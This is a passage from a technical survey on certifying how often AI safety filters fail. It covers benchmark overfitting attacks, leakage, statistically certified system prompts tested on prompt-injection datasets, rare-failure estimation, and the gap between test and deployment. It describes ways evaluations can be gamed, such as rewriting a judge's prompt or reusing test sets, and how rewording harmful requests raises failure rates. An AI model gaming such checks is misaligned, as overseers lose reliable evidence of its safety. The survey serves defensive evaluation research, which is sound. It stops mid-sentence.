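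Average inflation also can't serve as a guarantee, because an average of 0.1 points across hundreds of honest runs doesn't limit the inflation in a run where someone tries hard to pass. The vote of random classifiers, for example, gained ten points from 1,000 queries.

### More scores, more ways to overfit

Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for why reuse often does little harm. Researchers who respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, and learn very little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can disappear when a benchmark reports several scores.

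With a single score, each clear improvement lowers the best error by at least a fixed amount, so the number of improvements is limited. With several scores, users can weight them differently, so a model can be the best for one user but not for others. Suppose three models are tested in turn on two tasks, and their error rates are 10% and 90%, then 40% and 40%, then 90% and 10%. The second model is the best so far for someone who weights the tasks equally, and the third is the best for someone who cares only about the second task. Each new "best" reveals something about the test set, and the maximum number of new bests grows exponentially with the number of scores.

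Allouah and Duchi derive how large a test set must be to track the best of k submissions under every weighting of d scores, for a fixed accuracy and confidence. For any fixed d, the required size grows like log k, as it does for models fixed in advance. Once d exceeds some constant times log k, it grows like √k, which is as bad as answering k arbitrary adaptive queries. For a million submissions, ln k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, although the theory does not determine the constant factors. Publishing only the winner's name under each weighting does not avoid the √k growth.

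They also attacked four real language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. Each submission was a *router*, which sends every question to one of two existing models by a random rule. The attacker then combined the rules that had scored well into a final router by majority vote. In one setting, the attacker saw a new overall score only when it set a record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The table shows the gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions (90th percentile over 250 trials). It also shows how often the final router ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

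| Benchmark | Score gap, overall score only | Score gap, task scores | False winner, overall score only | False winner, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make by hand but easy to automate. Requiring a minimum improvement before releasing a score helps more when only the overall score is released than when task scores are. On HELM Capabilities, a minimum of half a percentage point reduced the share of false winners to 8% with the overall score, but only to 67% with task scores.

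Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Safety evaluations could plausibly do so, because they tend to report many numbers. The filter's developer might see a miss rate for each of ten kinds of harm and the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake. Each number helps the developer improve the filter but also makes the same 3,000 requests less suitable for certifying it.

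### Test items in the training data

Adaptive reuse can happen even if nobody outside the testing organisation sees a test question, because the scores alone reveal information about the test set. *Leakage* (contamination of the training data with test items) is a different problem. It can invalidate a certificate the first time anyone uses the test set, and correcting for the number of queries does not fix this.

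Leakage can also inflate scores by much more. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test items, the models scored between 98.9% and 100% on all five tasks. One of these was MNIST-1D, a small artificial task on which models tuned without the test items scored between 54% and 65%.

Partial leakage is harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 harmful requests were in the filter's training data, and the filter has learned to block those 1,000 but misses 1% of all others. It will miss about 20 of the 3,000 instead of 30. It then has about a 56% chance of getting a certificate for a failure rate of at most 1%. Without the leak, the chance would be 3.5%.

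Keeping the test set secret prevents leakage but not adaptive reuse. Drawing fresh requests for each certificate prevents both. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit leakage, but Allouah and Duchi's attack still produced false winners on it because all the submissions went to a single version of the benchmark.

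## Prompts chosen with evaluation data

A developer who builds the filter on a hosted language model usually can't change the model's weights, so they work mainly on the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to block. Statistically, the prompt is as much a part of the filter as the weights, so changing it creates a different filter, which can have a different failure rate. In experiments by Jawad and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with a short handwritten prompt missed 60% of the attacks in one test set, and 19% after a program called ProTeGi rewrote the prompt.

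Tuning the prompt on the test requests uses them to choose a model, so the ordinary test-set bound no longer holds. If the developer tries 20 prompts on the 3,000 harmful requests, and each prompt has a true miss rate just over 1%, with misses independent across prompts, the chance that at least one prompt gets a 95% bound of 1% or less is about 51%.

To keep the certificate valid, the developer can raise the failure-rate bound more for prompts that were given a lower probability beforehand, fix a list of prompts before the test, or limit the information the prompt search gets from the certification data.

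### A language model as the prior

Akinwande and colleagues introduced PAC-Bayesian bounds for prompts, using the image model CLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers. To make a classifier, one writes a prompt for each class, and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose prompt has the list most similar to the image's.

Their prior is a language model, LLaMA-7B, which gives every possible prompt a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The posterior puts all its weight on the chosen prompt, so the KL divergence is the prompt's negative log-probability:

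KL = −ln P(prompt) = −Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens), summed over all tokens in all class prompts

This is an Occam bound that gives more weight to natural-sounding prompts. Akinwande and colleagues use a square-root form:

R ≤ r + √( [ −ln P(prompt) + ln(n/δ) + 2 ] / (2n − 1) )

On ImageNet, a handwritten set of 1,000 class prompts had a training error of 24.3% and a test error of 25.6%. The bound at 99% confidence was 31.9%, about six percentage points above the test error. If every sequence of tokens had equal weight, the bound would be 44.8%. These figures imply a penalty of about 108 nats per class prompt with equal weights, but only about 15 with the language model's weights.

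Akinwande and colleagues also ran an automatic search that built each class prompt one token at a time, adding whichever token most improved training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reached a test error of 2.8%, with a bound of 6.3%. When they replaced some of the labels with random ones, accuracy fell on both the training and test images, so the search could not memorise the wrong labels as a large network can. This supports the idea that short prompts are a fairly simple class of models, even though there are a huge number of them.

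The kl form would be tighter. For handwritten CIFAR-10 prompts with an error of 4.0%, the published bound was 7.8%, while the kl form gives about 5.6% with the same inputs.

All these bounds assume that CLIP's image encoder was not trained on the images used to choose the prompt, which outsiders can't confirm. The prior has a similar but smaller problem, because the handwritten prompts came from earlier publications, including CLIP's own. If LLaMA's training text contained these prompts, LLaMA may have given them a higher probability partly because they had already worked well on these datasets. The effect is probably small for plain phrases, but a strict certificate would need a language model whose training text didn't include the results of earlier tuning.

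The amount of data is a more practical limitation. With 20 images per class on CIFAR-10, the automatic search had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. An ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's features had a test error of 3.8% but a bound of 259%.

System prompts are also longer than class prompts. Suppose the filter's prompt has 80 tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 3 nats under the language model, for a total of 240 nats. If the developer tunes this prompt on the 3,000 requests and it misses none of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 7.8%. With 15 misses, the bound is 9.6%.

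### A bound from 160 comments

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to get a useful bound from far fewer examples. They gave the language model context before it scored the prompt, so that prompts suited to the task became more probable. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to recognise hate speech in ETHOS, a public set of online comments. A search program rewrote the prompt for 200 steps to minimise the bound.

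A handwritten context describing the task gave the best result. With it, the search selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a complexity penalty of 17.4 nats. The prompt's error was 13.1% on the 160 comments used for the bound and 11.2% on test comments. The reported bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence. With no context, the best prompt's bound was 73.4% after an adjustment to the same number of comments.

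The paper's theorem does not establish these 90% bounds. Its first part bounds the *average* gap between empirical and true risk over repeated samples. Its second part uses Markov's inequality to get a probability bound, but does not specify the constants or the probability. If 17.4 nats is taken as the average KL, the first part gives an average gap of at most about 23 percentage points for the best prompt. Markov's inequality at 90% confidence multiplies this by ten, which makes the bound vacuous.

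The reported figures come from an older bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin, which does hold with a stated probability:

R ≤ r + √(2rC) + 2C, where C = [ KL + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

This formula gives 61% for the best prompt. The published 46.8% and the other figures adjusted to 160 comments match a version that ends in C instead of 2C. The 46.8% is still a valid upper limit if the other conditions hold, because the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives about 37% for the same inputs.

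One of those conditions is a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. The search program tested the more accurate prompts on more comments, which is a form of the early-stopping problem. Dividing δ among 300 possible sample sizes and the three contexts that Madras and colleagues tried corrects for this. It gives an Occam bound of about 39%, provided that the program tested each prompt on comments in random order and counted no comment twice. The 46.8% figure therefore still holds after this correction too. The remaining doubt is whether Gemini was trained on ETHOS, which was published by 2022.

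A program found the third context by searching for a text that maximised the probability of four prompts from an earlier run on the same task. A prior chosen this way needs its own data, so the theorem subtracts the examples used for the prior from the sample size. Madras and colleagues don't report setting any comments aside for it. Unless they did, the bound of 69.5% for this prior is invalid. This matters little because the handwritten context gave a tighter bound.

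Testing one finished prompt on 160 fresh comments, with the same 13.1% error, would give a bound of about 17%.

### A pool of prompts fixed in advance

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general procedure for certifying settings of a trained model, such as the threshold above which it raises an alarm. For prompts, it works as follows.

1. The developer writes N candidate prompts without using the certification set.
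2. For each prompt, the developer tests the hypothesis that its true risk is above the limit α. With pass/fail results, the p-value is F(k; n, α), the chance of k or fewer misses if the true rate were exactly α.
3. The developer certifies every prompt with a p-value of at most δ/N, which is the Bonferroni correction.
4. The developer deploys any certified prompt, and may use the same data to choose it.

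As with the Occam bound, the last step is safe because, with probability at least 1 − δ, *all* the certified prompts are within the limit. The filter's developer could therefore choose the certified prompt that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ by N. The developer ranks the prompts in advance, for example from strictest to most permissive, and tests them in that order at the full level δ until one fails. The procedure can certify a bad prompt only if it wrongly passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. For a limit of 1% on the 3,000 requests, each prompt may miss up to 20, compared with 15 under a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts. But if the first prompt fails, the developer gets no certificate, however good the others are. The ranking must also come from other data.

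*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to prompts. Besides the overall average loss, it lets a developer limit the average loss over the worst-served share of users, or how unequally losses fall across users. One experiment compared 20 system prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 user queries. A prompt was certified only if, with 95% confidence, at most 7.5% of its replies would have a toxicity score above 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful replies exceeded this limit on held-out queries, while the most helpful certified prompt stayed within it.

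Zollo and colleagues list several conditions that a developer could easily overlook. The language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, must be the same in the test as in deployment, and the company that hosts the model must not change it without notice. If no prompt passes, the method returns an empty set.

Jawad and colleagues use the same approach in a method called CPS, which generates the prompts automatically. CPS draws 20 overlapping samples from the training data and runs GEPA on each one. GEPA is a program that improves prompts by reflecting on their errors. CPS then computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each of the 20 prompts on a separate certification set, at a failure level of δ/20. Among the prompts with a bound of at most α, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

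### Search guided by certification results

CPS can certify only prompts in its pool, so it returns nothing if all 20 miss too many attacks. Jawad and colleagues therefore developed a second method, CRISP, which uses certification results to guide the search for new prompts. It starts from a short handwritten prompt and runs for 20 rounds.

1. **Loosen a certified prompt.** CRISP takes the certified prompt that allows the most harmless training requests. It shows a language model up to three harmless requests that this prompt wrongly blocks, and asks for a rewrite that allows them.
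2. **Tighten an uncertified prompt.** It takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks and asks for a rewrite that blocks up to three of the missed ones.
3. **Certify the new prompts.** CRISP bounds the miss rate of each rewrite with Guess and Check. The guess is a Clopper-Pearson bound on the training attacks, and the certification attacks serve as the holdout. If the guess is already above α, CRISP rejects the prompt without touching the holdout.
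4. **Choose.** At the end, CRISP picks the certified prompt that allows the most harmless requests in the certification set. The search has not used those requests before.

The failure level for each check is

β = δ · c_i · c_f / ν, where c_j = 6 / (π²(j + 1)²)

Here i is the number of earlier checks, f is the number that failed, and ν counts the possible histories with those values of i and f. The proof treats the search as a tree. Once the training data and the rewriter's random choices are fixed, each possible history of check results determines the next prompt, so one could in principle write out the whole tree before seeing the certification attacks. The levels β across all its branches sum to at most δ, so a union bound covers every prompt the search could have reached.

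Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets. BIPIA contains documents with hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, and Deepset contains direct attempts to do the same. The other two contain chatbot replies that leak a confidential system prompt or personal data. The researchers used 20% of each dataset for training, 60% for certification and 20% for the final test, and set δ to 10%. On each of the two prompt-injection datasets, they tested two language models at three limits on missed attacks, which makes 12 settings in total. The table shows the final test results, and a dash means the method certified no prompt.

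| Model and dataset | Limit | CPS: attacks missed / harmless allowed | CRISP: attacks missed / harmless allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | – | 2% / 83% |
| | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | – | 1% / 78% |
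| | 20% | – | 14% / 85% |
| | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | – | 4% / 94% |
| | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings and CPS in eight. In seven of the eight settings where both succeeded, CPS allowed at least as many harmless requests as CRISP, and in one of those seven it allowed far more (84% against 58%). Both methods certified a prompt on the two datasets of chatbot replies, where the limit was 30%.

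Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test, though Deepset's test split has only 55 attacks. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random redraws of BIPIA, with 10 rounds each and limits of 20% and 30%. CRISP issued 99 certificates in 100 runs, and the test miss rate was below the limit every time. The 10% failure level allowed up to ten false certificates, so the method is quite conservative. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits.

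Feedback from the certification set may explain CRISP's better results, but so may its different goal, and the experiments can't separate the two. GEPA, which fills the pool for CPS, optimises prompts for average accuracy, while CRISP's rewriter aims for a particular limit on missed attacks. In one run with a 20% limit, the first rewrite produced a certified prompt that missed 1% of the test attacks but allowed only half of the harmless requests. Ten rounds raised that share to 83%, and 30 more rounds didn't improve it. A fixed pool that included a few very cautious prompts might have filled most of the gaps in the CPS results, but the experiments don't test this.

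The small datasets also limited how much feedback CRISP could use. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, so by the fifth check even a prompt that misses none of them has a training bound of 10.6%, which is above the 10% limit. CRISP therefore can't certify any prompt after the fourth check. The pool has a similar problem, since a CPS prompt can miss at most five of Deepset's 149 certification attacks to meet the same limit.

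### What the certificates exclude

A certificate from CPS or CRISP covers one prompt used with one model, so the developer needs a new certificate whenever the host updates the model. The certificates also assume that future attacks come from the same mix as those in the certification set, and that each attacker makes only one attempt. Jawad and colleagues ran the model with deterministic outputs and leave random outputs as an open problem. The CPS guarantee would still hold for random outputs if each test request got a single independent run, but the proof for CRISP would need to be extended.

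The guarantee for harmless requests is much weaker than the one for attacks. It ensures only that the chosen prompt allows about as many harmless requests as the best *certified* prompt, within a tolerance that depends on the sample size. For CPS on BIPIA, with 897 harmless certification requests, the tolerance is about 12 percentage points at 90% confidence. There is no guarantee that the best certified prompt itself allows many harmless requests.

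The limits of 10% to 30% are also far too high for the worst harms. To certify a limit of 1% with δ at 10%, CPS would need to be tested on 528 attacks without a failure. By its twentieth check, CRISP would need 925 attacks without a failure in each of the training and certification sets, even if every earlier check had succeeded. BIPIA, the largest of the four datasets, has 301 attacks for training and 903 for certification.

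### Data, tightness and freedom to search

The table compares the methods for the running example at 95% confidence, assuming the final prompt misses 0.5% of the requests in every set. PAC-Bayes uses all 3,000 requests for both the search and the bound. The other methods use 1,000 requests to develop prompts and 2,000 to certify them.

| Method | Bound | What the developer may try |
|---|---|---|
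| PAC-Bayes, prompt of 240 nats | 9.6% | Any prompt, at a price that grows with its length |
| Guess and Check, 20th check with no failures | 2.0% | New prompts after every result |
| Fixed pool of 20 prompts | 1.1% | 20 prompts written before certification |
| One finished prompt | 0.85% | Anything, but only on the 1,000 development requests |

PAC-Bayes needs no separate certification set, but system prompts are too long for it to give a tight bound. Even a system prompt as short as the hate speech prompt (17.4 nats) would have a bound of about 1.8%. The Guess and Check bound is looser than the pool's mainly because it is computed from the 1,000 training requests.

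The simplest method, which also gives the tightest bound, is to pick the best candidate on development data and then run a single Clopper-Pearson check at the full level δ. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares this method with the Bonferroni approach for choosing a threshold. If the single candidate fails its check, the developer has no certified prompt. A pool of 20 raises the bound only from 0.85% to 1.1% and gives the developer 20 chances to pass, so a small pool that includes some deliberately strict prompts is probably the best default. Feedback from the certification set is worth using only if the developer has plenty of labelled attacks and can't find a good prompt with the training data alone.

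### Other choices that count as selection

A developer can fit other choices to the test data besides the prompt's wording. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* applies its guarantee to the "complete frozen pipeline", which includes the steps that generate candidate answers, clean them up and select among them. The following choices for the filter need the same treatment as the prompt.

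- **Few-shot examples.** Many prompts include worked examples for the model to imitate. Each combination of instructions and examples is a separate candidate, so five instructions and five examples make 25, as in an illustration by Zollo and colleagues.
- **Thresholds.** Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify systems that may decline to answer. Such a system has one threshold for risk and another for abstaining. They fix a grid of pairs before certification, and their guarantee covers whichever pair the developer then picks.
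- **The judge's prompt.** If a language model scores the outputs, its prompt defines the loss. A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt after reading the failures can lower the measured failure rate without changing the filter.
- **Retries.** If the filter's answers are random, running the test three times and reporting the best run is a choice among three results. A filter that itself asks the model again after an unreadable reply must do the same in the test.
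- **Handling of odd cases.** Someone has to decide what an unreadable reply counts as. Jawad and colleagues treat it as permission, the cautious choice when measuring missed attacks. Removing "mislabelled" requests after seeing which ones the filter missed is also selection.

Choices that the developer lists in advance require only a modest correction. Five instructions, three sets of examples, four thresholds and two model versions make 120 candidates. For a limit of 1% on the 3,000 requests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the number of misses allowed from 20 to 13. Unrecorded choices are a bigger problem, because the correction depends on the number of candidates and the developer can't reconstruct it afterwards.

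If none of 20 prompts passes, the developer may write 20 more and test them on the same requests, as long as the developer reserved part of δ for a second pool in advance and learned only that no prompt in the first pool had passed.

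## Failures too rare for the test set to show

If the filter blocks all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, the developer can certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If it then receives ten million harmful requests, up to 10,000 could still get through. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

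By the rule of three, certifying that a filter misses at most one in a million harmful requests, at 95% confidence, takes about three million harmful requests without a miss. At one minute per request, labelling the test set would take 50,000 hours. The labels would also have to be almost perfect. If one in 100,000 of the requests labelled harmful is harmless, a perfect filter will let about 30 harmless requests through and fail the test, because they count as misses.

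Researchers in safety-critical software described the same limit in the early 1990s. Confirming aviation's rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In US traffic, roughly one person dies per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers takes about 300 million miles without a death.

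### One prompt or the average over prompts

When a model's output is random, each prompt has its own failure probability, and the true risk is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. A true risk of 0.1% could mean that every harmful request gets through one time in 1,000, or that one request in 1,000 always gets through and the rest never do. Running each request once can't distinguish these cases, and both lead to about 10,000 failures in ten million requests. But an attacker who sends the same request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case, while repeating a request never helps in the second.

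In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that real models are often closer to the first case. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

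Another language model judged the replies. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as failures even if every reply were harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that such mistakes explain only a small part of Llama's 74%, unless the judge errs more often on Llama's replies.

The failure probability of one prompt is also a poor guide to that of similar prompts, so a developer who certifies one wording of a request learns little about the others. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make the rewordings more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19%.

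### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the failure probabilities of individual queries to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. Let T(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

−ln T(n) = A·n^(−c)

and fit the constants A and c to the ten worst queries in the evaluation. Suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln T falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, when n grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

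The formula comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel type, after transforming the probabilities. Some assumption about the tail is unavoidable. If a developer tests 1,000 queries and users send another 100,000 from the same distribution, there is a 99% chance that the worst query is among the users', and the test alone can't limit how much worse it is than the tested ones.

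To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. They fitted the curve to evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries, was too low 72% of the time.

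The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by one order of magnitude or less, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts based on ten data points depend heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The experiments also extended the curve only to deployments about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending it by a factor of a million.

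Angell and colleagues made a less ambitious forecast, using sampled replies instead of one fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the results for the other 70% well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so both sets probably contained versions of the same request, which makes prediction easier.

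### Making failures more common

Both kinds of forecast need the failure probabilities of individual prompts, which are expensive to measure by direct sampling. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing replies from a modified model that fails more often, called the *proposal*. Each reply y gets a weight p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate from k replies is

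(1/k) Σ [ p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) ] · loss(yᵢ)

On average this equals the original model's failure probability, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original can. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the proposal's failure rate, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

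[ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ] / k

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the failures of the two models. It is zero if the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In that ideal case, with r = 50%, 100 replies give a standard error of 10%. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, direct sampling needs 100 million replies to do as well.

Angell and colleagues build the proposal distribution by shifting the model's internal activations, then partly mix the original model back in to keep the importance weights from varying too much. Their estimates mostly matched those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. This comparison can't confirm very small probabilities, because it used 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests with no failures in those samples. They report one probability of 5 in a trillion, which no direct test could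 verify.

Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate accurately, such as a particular rare token appearing somewhere in the output. For each event, they trained a proposal by adjusting the model's weights, penalizing large departures from the original model. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 128 replies from a trained GPT-2 proposal typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the truth in 95% of runs. Even counting the compute used for training, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for single-token events rarer than one in ten million. For events that required several tokens, the efficiency gain was at most 35-fold. A harmful plan carried out over many steps is probably closer to this harder case.

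Liu and colleagues use *weighted ensemble sampling*, which needs no proposal distribution. The method generates many replies in parallel and pauses at checkpoints to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies replies in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The total weight of the replies that end in failure is the estimate of the failure rate, and it is right on average however the groups are chosen.

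In a test on a small story-writing model, the true probability was about 1.2 in 100,000. For the three best versions, the average of 40 runs came within 5% of this value, but even the best version had a standard deviation of 1.6 times the true probability on a single run. The best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, while a version with poorly chosen groups needed more than twice as many. Judging by the reported spread, the method of Angell and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many as direct sampling on this prompt.

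*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics. When Yang and colleagues tried the paper's method on their own events, it found no examples of any event rarer than about one in 100,000.

These methods generally need access to the model's token probabilities or internal activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs only prompts and replies, and estimates an average over prompts. But it draws the prompts from an artificial distribution built with another language model, so its estimates don't measure how often real users' requests cause failures.

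### Failures that the proposal doesn't reach

An importance sampling estimate can be right on average and still be far too low almost every time. Suppose a model fails in two ways, with probabilities of one in ten million and nine in ten million, for a total of one in a million. The proposal produces the first kind of failure half the time, but the second only as often as the original model does. In 99.9% of runs with 1,000 replies, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about one in ten million. In nearly all the other runs, it appears once, with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about one in 1,000.

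In a typical run, the failures have similar weights, so the estimate looks precise even though it is ten times too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't confirm that the proposal distribution reaches unseen failures.

Liu and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of error by widening the definition of a toxic story after sampling, which raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal had been built for the narrower definition. All four versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed within 15% of the true probability. Anyone who changes the definition of harm should therefore build a new proposal before relying on the estimate.

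### Choosing how to score an estimate

Researchers compare these methods on events with known probabilities, and the ranking depends on how they score errors. With squared relative error, an estimate of zero scores 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81. A method that always estimates zero can therefore score better than a cautious one that errs on the high side. Measuring errors in orders of magnitude penalizes estimates ten times too high and ten times too low equally, but it gives an estimate of zero an infinite error.

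Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate e, it is

q^(α−2) ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to e

The small number ε keeps the score finite at zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The table shows the scores for a true probability of one in a billion, using the values of ε from the experiments.

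| Estimate | Squared relative error | Orders of magnitude | New score, α = 1.5 | New score, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | 30 | 3,000 |
| Ten times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Ten times too high | 81 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Parulekar and Liu tested four methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a transformer's most probable output on random inputs. The transformers had one to four layers. Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, and these often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent. Its estimates tended to be too high.

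The paper's own method, a form of *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a 10% chance given the one before. With α = 1.5, this method scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

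The second scoring rule suits decisions about releasing a model better, because an underestimate can lead to harm while an overestimate mostly leads to more testing. But a method that overestimated on these small models could underestimate on a larger one. The reference values are also uncertain, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, among which an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times.

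### Which methods give a guarantee

Of these methods, only direct counting gives an upper bound with a stated confidence for a finite sample. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend on a model of the tail, as does Parulekar and Liu's multilevel splitting, which samples activations from a fitted distribution whose tail has an assumed shape. Importance sampling and weighted ensemble sampling don't assume a tail shape, but their accuracy depends on conditions that can't be confirmed from the sample.

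| Method | What it measures | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, one run per request | Average over requests | Upper bound | Independent requests from one distribution |
| Clopper-Pearson, many runs of one prompt | One prompt | Upper bound | Independent runs |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | One prompt | Lower bound | A reply that becomes harmful stays harmful |
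| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Worst of n prompts | Forecast | The tail follows the fitted curve |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | One prompt | Estimate | The proposal reaches the failures that matter |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | One prompt | Estimate | Enough samples to reach the rare failures |
| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Average over random inputs | Estimate | Activations follow the fitted distribution |

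The tree search treats all possible replies as branches of a tree and explores those that seem most likely to be harmful. It adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a lower bound that holds with certainty if the harm labels are correct. It can prove that a model sometimes fails, but not that failures are rare. In one experiment with a budget of 1,000 tokens, Nazeri and colleagues got a lower bound of about 4 in ten million, while the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to 5%.

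Importance sampling can give a valid upper bound, but it then no longer reduces the number of replies needed. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each full reply comes from the original model or from the proposal. No weight can then exceed 2, so the bounds for losses with a fixed maximum apply. But a kind of failure that the proposal never produces will appear half as often as in direct sampling. After 3,000 replies without a failure, its probability under the original model could still be 0.2%, twice the bound from direct sampling.

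No proposal avoids this problem. The probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so a proposal that makes some replies more likely must make others less likely. If the undiscovered failures are among the replies it makes less likely, importance sampling needs more replies than direct sampling to find them.

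## Differences between the test and deployment

Every bound so far limits the failure rate on the distribution that produced the sample. If deployed requests come from a different distribution, the certificate can be correct and still place no limit on how often the filter fails in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the extreme case of a model that fails only on requests that hardly ever appear in the test but make up nearly all real traffic.

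The same paper compares AdvBench and a similar public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. According to the paper, there is no known large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

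### Requests that the test lacked

Suppose a share ε of the harmful requests in deployment are of a kind that the test lacked, and the rest follow the tested distribution. In the worst case the filter misses every request of the new kind. If B is the test-set bound, then

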